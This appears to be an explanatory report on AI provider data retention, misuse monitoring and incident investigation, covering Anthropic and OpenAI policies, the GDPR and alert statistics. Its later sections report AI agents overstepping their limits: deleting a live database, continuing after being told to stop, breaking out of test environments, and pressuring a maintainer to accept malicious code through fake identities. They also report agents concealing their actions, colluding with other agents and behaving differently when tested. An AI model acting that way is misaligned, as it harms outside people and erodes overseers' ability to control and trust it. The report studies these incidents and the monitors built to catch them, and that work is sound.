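OpenAI can apply Safety Retention when it considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. Anthropic's June policy is fairly similar, but Anthropic kept everything from everyone who used the model, while OpenAI keeps only flagged content from selected customers.

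### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

EFS also puts the content in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen customer credentials and of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these systems can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

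When the systems find something, they create a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or through an API. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team must look those up in the stored data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. That is a reasonable trade for a large bank with analysts on duty at night, but a small company might have nobody to read a Safety Case over the weekend.

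It is less clear what Anthropic itself learns. Help Net Security reported that nobody at Anthropic reads the signal, but Anthropic's software produces it, and Anthropic would need some version of the result to suspend an abusive account. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment, so Anthropic may learn nothing.

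Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A company could in principle store its own data and still allow Anthropic's staff to review flagged content, so the product's name doesn't show who can read a conversation.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. Eligible organisations can use it on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

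| Arrangement | Content kept | Where it sits | Encryption keys | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for Covered Models | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on the services they manage | Anthropic's or the cloud company's, with customer keys as an option for some | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers, usually after a flag, on services Anthropic runs |
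| EFS with every option on | Prompts and outputs; length of the monitoring window not public | Customer's cloud account | Customer's | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled exchanges, for 30 days | Customer's cloud account | Customer's keys available | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI Private Retention | Flagged and sampled exchanges | OpenAI | Encrypted; the August preview described customer keys | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
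| OpenAI Safety Retention | Flagged exchanges | OpenAI | Not specified | OpenAI's staff |

EFS probably gives an investigator more evidence than Private Safety Processing does, because it doesn't seem to limit storage to selected exchanges.

### Is retention worth the loss of privacy?

The privacy case is clearest for a law firm. Its prompts may contain privileged material, meaning communications between lawyer and client that a court normally cannot force either to reveal. Giving outsiders access can endanger that protection. Hospitals and banks have similar duties of confidentiality, and many people in their records never chose an AI provider. If the PocketOS agent had opened a bookings table, it could have sent Anthropic the names of travellers who may never have heard of Anthropic, Cursor or PocketOS.

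Anthropic says its staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, usually because an automated check has flagged it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. These safeguards work well for ordinary prompts but less well for flagged ones, which staff can read and Anthropic can keep past 30 days. A criminal defence firm whose agent sorts through a client's malware will send prompts that look a lot like an attack, so the most sensitive files may be the ones reviewers are most likely to read.

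The safety case rests on harm that unfolds over many requests. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI gives an example closer to malfunction, in which an agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. A check of only the latest action could miss the earlier order.

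Monitoring a large bank's traffic is useful even though the bank is an unlikely attacker, because a thief who steals its API key can send requests as the bank. Each of those requests may seem ordinary, and only a comparison with the bank's usual traffic would reveal the theft. The bank therefore has good reason to want this kind of monitoring.

A better objection, based on an observation by Help Net Security, is that Anthropic argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but does not show that detection needs 30 days in particular. An attacker who knows the window can also spread an operation over a longer period. Nobody has published figures on how many attacks a provider would miss with a seven-day window or catch with a ninety-day one. Without them, 30 days is best understood as a reasonable convention that matches what both companies already did for ordinary customers.

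Storing the data with the customer resolves much of the dispute. It works well for malfunctions and stolen accounts, but badly when the customer is misusing the model, because that customer then receives the alert and controls the evidence. OpenAI keeps some protection because it still receives the category and severity. Both companies also decide who is eligible, which should exclude most anonymous attackers. Customer-held storage is therefore sensible for established companies, but it would be a poor arrangement for anyone who signs up with a credit card.

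### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility for personal data between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor must follow the controller's documented instructions.

If the GDPR applied to the PocketOS case, a car rental firm would probably be the controller of its travellers' data and PocketOS its processor. Cursor and Anthropic would be further processors. A processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor, which explains some of the paperwork that Anthropic's customers complained about.

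The GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets, and it doesn't forbid a processor to keep data for 30 days. CX Today therefore overstated the law when it reported that some companies couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements. The GDPR does require a lawful purpose, suitable contracts and security, and it forbids keeping personal data longer than the purpose needs. That is another reason it would help to know whether detection needs 30 days. The GDPR still applies to the provider under zero data retention (ZDR), because running a model on personal data counts as processing even if the provider stores nothing.

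Under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why to use personal data becomes a controller for that use. A provider that keeps a bank's prompts to enforce its own usage policy, or to study how agents fail, could therefore become a controller. It would then need its own legal basis and would owe duties directly to the people whose data it uses. The risk looks smaller under EFS, where the customer stores the data and decides how to handle the alerts, though the provider still designs the checks.

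### When a court orders a company to keep logs

A legal duty to preserve records overrides a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered consumer users of ChatGPT and API customers on standard terms, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It did not cover API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), for whom OpenAI had no logs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under the order ended in September 2025.

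The case strengthened the privacy argument for ZDR by showing that a lawsuit against the provider can override a 30-day retention limit. It also illustrates a problem for victims, since a preservation order can't recover records that the provider has already deleted or never stored.

Someone harmed by an agent therefore has to act quickly. In US civil cases, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit over an incident has to keep relevant records even before a judge orders it to. A provider that doesn't know about the incident has no such reason to pause its deletions. US investigators seeking a warrant or another legal order can also require providers of communications and remote computing services to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the request once. It is not settled how far these rules cover a model API.

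If the records are in the customer's cloud account, a court would normally direct any order for them to the customer. This may suit the provider, but the customer could be the company the victim wants to sue. The customer's duty to preserve evidence would then include switching off automatic deletion, and records could be lost if nobody remembers to do it.

### An incident discovered after 45 days

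Suppose a property management company has an agent that sends documents to contractors. On 1 October the agent attaches the wrong spreadsheet and emails 200 tenants' bank details to a plumber, who opens the message on 15 November and reports it. The requests looked routine, so no automated check flagged them, and nobody asked the provider to keep the records. The 30-day limit for keeping them passed on 31 October, about two weeks before the plumber's report.

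| Arrangement in October | What the provider probably still has | What the company or its cloud host may have |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard terms | Account and usage data, plus any stored conversation that nobody has deleted | The company's own logs |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | The same, though the abuse logs never held the content | The company's own logs |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Account and usage data | The company's own logs |
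| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Account and usage data, perhaps an index entry | The company's own logs. If the sampling rule picked the exchange, the record expired on 31 October |
| OpenAI, Private Retention or Safety Retention | Account and usage data | The company's own logs |
| Anthropic, standard terms or a Covered Model | Account and usage data | The company's own logs |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Account and usage data | The company's own logs |
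| Anthropic, EFS with customer storage | Little or no content | Prompts and outputs, if the company set its storage to keep them past the monitoring window |
| Claude on Bedrock or the Google-managed service | No content | The company's own logs. Amazon or Google has probably deleted anything it kept under the Covered Models rule |

If the exchange had been flagged on 1 October, several rows of the table would be different. On standard terms, Anthropic could still have the content in 2028. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI might also still have the flagged content if it had a reason to keep it past 30 days. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have the category and severity of any alert, but the exchange would have expired in the customer's storage.

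The date of discovery matters as much as the contract. If the plumber had opened the email on 20 October, the company could have asked its provider to preserve the session, which on standard terms would still have existed. The 30 days start when the agent acts, so each day the email goes unread leaves less time to investigate.

By 15 November the company mostly depends on its own logs. Its mail server should show which file went to whom. If the company saved the agent's session, it can also find the tool call that attached the spreadsheet and the search results that came before that call. If the agent ran on a Claude model, the saved session may also include the encrypted hidden reasoning, which the company would have to send to Anthropic to decrypt.

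## How providers notice harmful agents, and which ones they miss

No automated check flagged the misdirected spreadsheet. These checks mainly look for breaches of the provider's usage policy, and emailing a file to a contractor doesn't breach it. The checks have helped providers catch spies and thieves, sometimes after weeks of activity, but they are much less likely to catch an agent that accidentally harms its own deployer.

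### From a request to an alert

Detection usually involves four stages, and each later stage handles less traffic but needs more information:

1. **Check on each request.** A classifier scores the prompt, the output or both for signs of a forbidden activity, such as writing malware. It needs only the text in front of it, so it works under zero data retention (ZDR) and can block an output before the customer's software receives it.
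2. **Correlation.** Software compares requests across time and accounts. It needs stored content, or at least stored scores, and some way of telling which requests belong together.
3. **Threshold.** The provider decides how much suspicion should trigger an alert. To set the level sensibly, it needs examples of harmful and harmless traffic, and an idea of how many alerts its reviewers can handle.
4. **Review.** A person reads the flagged material. Anthropic argues that people still add value here by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. The reviewer needs the content and often some outside facts, such as whether a company hired the person who is probing its network.

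Providers don't publish the details of their own monitoring systems, but *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for research. The system gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When the sum of a group's highest scores exceeds a threshold, a language model reviews the related requests together to check whether they belong to one attack. The system added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

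In simulated traffic, the system caught attacks spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor did. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic. They tested at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a real provider probably has far more.

An alert also has to arrive at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. An alert before the window interrupts legitimate work, and one after it comes too late to prevent the harm. The paper tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. Many distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones, but all timed their alerts poorly when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps.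 When the harmful instruction came from a tool's result instead, the window was typically two messages long, which leaves no time for a person to step in.

### What gave real operations away

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known detection. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators claimed to be security testers, and each task they gave Claude looked legitimate on its own.

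Anthropic's report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress a little more detail that December. The hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), states that Anthropic uses classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns analysts write to recognise malicious code. One of these systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, so parts of the campaign may have run for about three weeks. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considered two weeks fast for such a complex detection, but noted that an automated attacker had been free to work on 30 targets during that time.

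Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont complained that it had no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to see prompts, failures and how often people had to intervene. Both comments appear in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The technology news site The Stack added that Anthropic had not named any of the hacking tools involved.

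Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with partners. That partly answers Beaumont, but outsiders still can't tell whether the volume of requests, their content or something else triggered the alert, so they can't judge whether a slower attacker would have escaped detection.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, lists internet addresses and other indicators. In one of its cases, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month in the spring of 2026, using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic counted 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations, and found that the hacktivist had got into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist's software mixed malicious requests with the key owners' normal traffic, so those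 requests would have seemed to come from established customers. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks.

Anthropic does not explain what exposed either operation, and nobody outside the company can check how well its detection worked. A victim can search its logs for the published addresses, so a social media user quoted by The National (2026) went too far in objecting that nobody can verify such claims.

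Other detections began with outside help. In the same September report, Anthropic credits the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner with a tip about a Russian-speaking user who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one account's registration email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A classifier that processes only prompts and outputs would not have had access to that address.

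Threat reports describe only the operations that somebody caught, so they can't show how many a provider misses. A provider may also see only part of an operation, because attackers seldom stick to one platform and may use different companies' models at different points, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The known cases are also few compared with the traffic. Anthropic based an analysis of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week.

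### Why most alerts are false

When harmful runs are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a provider handles 10 million agent runs a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day, it would flag 95 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Runs a day | Flagged | Not flagged |
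|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 95 of the roughly 10,100 alerts are real, which is under 1%. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. Halving the false alarm rate would remove 5,000 false alerts a day, while perfect detection would add only five real ones. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 harmless runs.

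A false alarm rate of 0.1% is already ambitious. The ordinary monitor that Brown and colleagues used caught nearly every attack contained in a single session, but its false alarm rate was 5% per session, which would give the provider in this example 500,000 false alarms a day. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors a rate of up to 10%. Those rates are reasonable for comparing monitors in research, but no provider could act on every alert at those rates.

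At five minutes each, even 10,100 alerts would require more than 100 full-time reviewers. A slower, more careful automated check could filter the alerts first. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would get a manageable 86 or so real alerts and 100 false ones. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the second check may well flag the same harmless runs as the first, such as authorised tests of a company's defences.

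Correlating flags across runs can help a great deal when the harm is repeated. Suppose a provider acts only after flagging three runs from the same account in a day. If false alarms were random, a harmless account with 20 runs a day would have about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching three flags, while an attacker with 20 harmful runs would almost certainly reach three. Real false alarms aren't random, since a security testing company might trigger them all day. A bigger problem is that this method does little to catch accidents. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with one command, so a monitor that required three flagged runs would have missed it.

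### When to act without a person

If the provider in this example automatically suspended every flagged run, it would stop about 105 harmless runs for each harmful one. Using an alert to trigger a closer automated check is more reasonable, because a false alarm then does little harm. Keeping the record for longer also does fairly little harm, though the customer loses some privacy.

Stronger automatic action makes sense once other evidence has pointed to a smaller group of suspicious accounts. If the provider applied the same monitor only to accounts where 1 in 100 runs is harmful, about 90% of its alerts would flag runs that really are harmful. Some outputs may also be dangerous enough to block despite many false alarms, provided few customers have a legitimate need for them.

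The disruption caused by stopping an agent also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for the company's own tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic can tolerate false alarms there because it can usually run the test again. A false alarm that stops a customer's agent halfway through the payroll is more disruptive.

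Human reviewers make errors too, and someone who has just cleared 100 false alarms in a row will be tempted to clear the next one. In the same post, Anthropic admits that reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Why accidents are harder to detect

A classifier can look for activities that the provider forbids, but a malfunctioning agent may do only permitted things. Deleting a storage volume doesn't break any usage rule, and the PocketOS request probably didn't show that the volume held live data or that Crane had not approved the deletion.

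Pramod and colleagues tested guard models, which are ready-made classifiers that label text safe or unsafe under a written policy. The models they tested had no category for an agent that obeys instructions planted by an outsider, or for one that makes a mistake on its own.

The benchmark measured how well each monitor ranked harmful runs above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For planted instructions, monitors that judged the material sent to the agent scored 0.52, while those that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99. An agent that follows planted instructions and one that malfunctions both do something the deployer never asked for, so a monitor that compared each action with the task might also have flagged the PocketOS agent when it took a token from an unrelated file.

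The PocketOS incident would have been a harder test for a monitor, though. A planted instruction often has nothing to do with the user's task, so the change of direction is easy to spot. The PocketOS agent was still working on its task when it chose a disastrous way around an obstacle. Coding agents also look through files and use credentials all the time, so a monitor that objected every time would quickly become a nuisance.

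Telling the monitor what the agent is allowed to do would help. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to give the monitor the same information. Few business prompts are likely to be this explicit, and written rules can miss harmful actions. PocketOS's rule, for example, was against destructive git commands, so a monitor that applied it literally would have allowed the deletion.

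An agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop is probably the easiest malfunction to detect, because the conversation can contain both the order and the later tool calls. In December 2025, a Cursor user told an agent to run nothing, and it kept working. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing partly for such cases, and it is one of the closest things to a malfunction alarm that a provider offers.

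Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may do something similar. Pogorelec says it can detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't list this among the signals the system looks for. In their announcements, neither company promises to catch ordinary accidents or gives accuracy figures, so a lack of alerts doesn't show that a customer's agents are working properly.

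Alerting customers does have an advantage for malfunctions, because the customer can find out what the agent was supposed to do. It also divides the work of checking alerts among customers. At the illustrative rates above, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get about ten false alarms a day and one real alert about every ten days. A small business with 100 runs a day would get a false alarm every ten days and a real alert about every three years. Its owner could settle most of them by asking whoever set the task, but might well have stopped reading the alerts by the time a real one arrived.

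### Should a provider watch its customers' agents?

The argument for general monitoring is strongest where nobody else is both able and motivated to look. The hacktivist's 42 targets couldn't see the requests to Claude, and the owners of the stolen keys may not have noticed a few more requests among their own. Anthropic could compare traffic across all these accounts. Some customers also want this help. Companies that Anthropic consulted already monitor their staff for insider threats and wanted to do the same for agents, but they worried that Anthropic's automated systems might not meet their regulatory standards.

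The objection to a provider monitoring everything is that it would be surveilling other firms' business. Prompts can reveal a company's unreleased products, negotiations and weaknesses. The provider may also compete with its customer. Cursor, for example, sends its users' code to Anthropic, which sells a rival coding agent. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will, but a company may still not want a rival's software to analyse its work.

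*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the provider stores it, for how long, and what it will do with it. A provider can explain how it will use the data fairly precisely if it looks for stolen keys and cyberattacks, but not if it looks for anything that might go wrong in a customer's business, because that could cover almost anything the customer does.

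Monitoring for malfunctions is also more intrusive than monitoring for misuse. To recognise the PocketOS deletion as a mistake, Anthropic would have had to know which systems were live, what each token was for and what Crane had approved. If it collected such details from every customer, it would hold detailed information about their systems that attackers would want to steal. It would also be guessing what each customer wanted, and customers would bear the consequences when it guessed wrong.

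Default monitoring is therefore easier to justify for serious misuse and stolen credentials than for malfunctions. An optional service, in which the customer states what its agents may do and receives the alerts, suits malfunctions better. But careless deployers, who need such a service most, are the least likely to sign up. Crane did not know what his token could do, so he probably would not have thought to set a monitor to watch for deletions.

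## How a provider can help investigate an incident

When no alert goes off, an investigation usually starts with a complaint. Somebody finds a deleted database or an intruder in their network, suspects an AI agent, and contacts whoever might know more. The model provider can then preserve its records, find the account, reconstruct the session, look for the cause, and test the explanation. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026.

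### Finding the account

If the deployer makes the complaint, the provider knows which account is involved and can stop deleting its records. An affected third party usually knows only what the agent did, so the provider has to search for the relevant records, which may expire before it finds them. The provider could keep all records from the day of the incident, but it would then be holding many other customers' data for longer than it promised.

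| What the victim has | What the provider can compare it with | Why the match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the harm | Times of requests | Many other customers' agents were running at that moment |
| Internet address | Address that called the API | The call may have come from an agent company's servers, and the agent may have reached the victim by another route |
| Text the agent wrote | Stored outputs | The provider may have kept no content, or the software may have changed the wording |
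| Message ID | The exchange itself | Only the customer's side normally has the ID |

At the previous section's illustrative rate of 10 million runs a day, about 7,000 runs start every minute, so the time of an incident alone does little to identify the run responsible. The text an agent posted is much more useful. The wording of a comment normally appears in a tool call that the model produced, so an exact search of stored outputs could find it. The search should exclude the model's inputs, because any agent that later reads the public comment will have the same words in its tool results.

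A search of every customer's text would include the text of banks and law firms, so a provider would reasonably ask for some proof of harm before running it.

Scott Shambaugh's case shows how hard it can be to trace an agent to its operator. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Nobody knew who operated the agent. According to Shambaugh, it seemed to run on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so there was no agent company to ask.

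He had the agent's GitHub username, the full text of the post and the times, but none of these identifies a model. He would have had to ask several providers to search their records, and if the agent was running on a downloaded open-weight model, none of them would have had records of it. GitHub, where the agent had submitted its code, was probably better placed to help, since it would have had the account's registration details.

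The operator later contacted Shambaugh, still anonymously, and told him that the agent had switched between several providers' models, so no single company could see everything it did. No provider is publicly known to have helped trace the agent. But if a provider hosted the model that wrote the post and kept its outputs, searching those outputs for the post's exact text within 30 days would probably have found the account. The provider could then have forwarded a message from Shambaugh to the operator without revealing the operator's identity.

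### What evidence the cause requires

Once the provider has joined the requests into a session, making sense of it can take a long time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released a tool for this. AISI's *Transect* (2026) explains that language models can sort and interpret a long transcript but sometimes make mistakes, so reviewers need to check the passages behind each judgement.

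To decide what to look for, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from the pilot's error to the airline's procedures. For AI agents they propose three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt and scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools.
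- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did.

At PocketOS, the agent's guess that the deletion would affect only staging was a cognitive error. The token that could delete storage was a contextual factor, and whatever stopped Cursor's guardrails from working was probably a system factor. Fixing any one of these might have saved the database, so an investigation shouldn't end at the first plausible cause.

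Ezell and colleagues also name three classes of evidence. Activity logs record what the agent received, reasoned and did, and are the best evidence of cognitive errors. System documentation and access help investigators identify system factors by letting them learn how the developers built the agent and examine it. Information about the tools helps them identify many contextual factors, such as what a token permitted.

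Ezell and colleagues recommend that both developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators who ask. That seems right because in the PocketOS case, Anthropic, Cursor and Railway would each have held only part of it.

Documentation doesn't always reveal the cause of an incident, even to the company that wrote it, so investigators often have to run experiments as well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. In an explanation quoted by Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

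### The UK AI Security Institute's runaway test

In July 2026, another open-source maintainer received an unwelcome code change from an agent. This time, the organisation running the agent discovered the incident itself. Its investigation with Anthropic is the public case that comes closest to a provider examining a customer's agent.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of seven models on two simulated networks. The agents had to break into the networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on so the agents could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, which providers let it do as a trusted tester.

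On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

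AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which created fake identities to pressure a project's maintainer to accept its code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and notified GitHub before publishing.

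The early explanation was that some task prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, and that hard tasks may push models towards drastic methods. AISI partly checked this using runs it already had and found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. In its own account, OpenAI also pointed to the prompt, which named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

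AISI, not Anthropic or OpenAI, caught the problem, by monitoring its own network. It also had the transcripts. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour. A deployer that keeps complete sessions can do much of the investigation before the provider responds.

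### Replaying the session

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. The natural explanation was that it was mistaken about where it was. AISI tested this explanation and published the results on 23 October.

If a mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by restarting the agent at the point where it was about to submit its malicious code. They gave it a compaction summary of its earlier work, after removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the agent's tool calls.

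Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 statements in place. When the researchers asked it directly about the situation, it was more likely than not, after about four statements, to answer that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. A simple mistake therefore doesn't explain why it continued the attack, since it could give the right answer when asked.

When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", 3 of 25 replays continued. They rightly found those three concerning, since the instruction could hardly have been clearer. But the drop from 25 to 3 is useful to anyone who deploys agents, because it suggests that a plain prohibition works much better than giving the model facts and expecting it to draw its own conclusion.

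Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it continue. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be a planted bot because the project contained a settings file for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers have such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the target was simulated.

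They next checked whether the incident was a fluke by running eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

These percentages are hard to apply to real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Claude models were also more likely to recognise a test of their conduct, and may have behaved better for that reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models knowing they were in a test. More replays of the same kind won't settle this if the models can tell they are replays.

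The two organisations had worked closely together. A few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. AISI also had the models' full reasoning but had no information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was bad, but they have only indirect evidence.

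Anthropic released its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It examines the main transcript in depth and then the other eight in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task. Both studies appeared almost three months after the attack.

### A search that missed a case

Anthropic had already investigated incidents from its own tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review its records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth case and changed the explanation of the others.

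The July report relied on a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agents that carried out the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting material for an outside investigator. The set included an attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January.

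Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for harmful behaviour.

This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, though the reviewer was an Anthropic model and saw only what the search's first stage passed on. The January attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months. If a customer's agent had carried it out under standard terms, the provider would normally have deleted the session long before anyone searched for it.

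The gap also matters for how people read a provider's early statements. "We found three incidents" was true on 30 July, but it didn't mean there were only three. When a victim asks whether a provider's model was involved and the provider says no, it ought to explain which records it searched and how, because the answer depends on both.

### An explanation that changed

In all four incidents, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In July Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures. In its reasoning, Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed.

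By September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

Researchers used several methods to reach the new conclusion, starting with reading the model's actions and full reasoning. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model had several times noticed signs that the internet was real and reasoned that its next step would work whether or not it was.

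The researchers also showed individual tool results from the session to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to understand, but something about the task had affected how the model interpreted it.

Asking the model follow-up questions was less reliable. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. That is another reason to be careful with the PocketOS agent's "confession".

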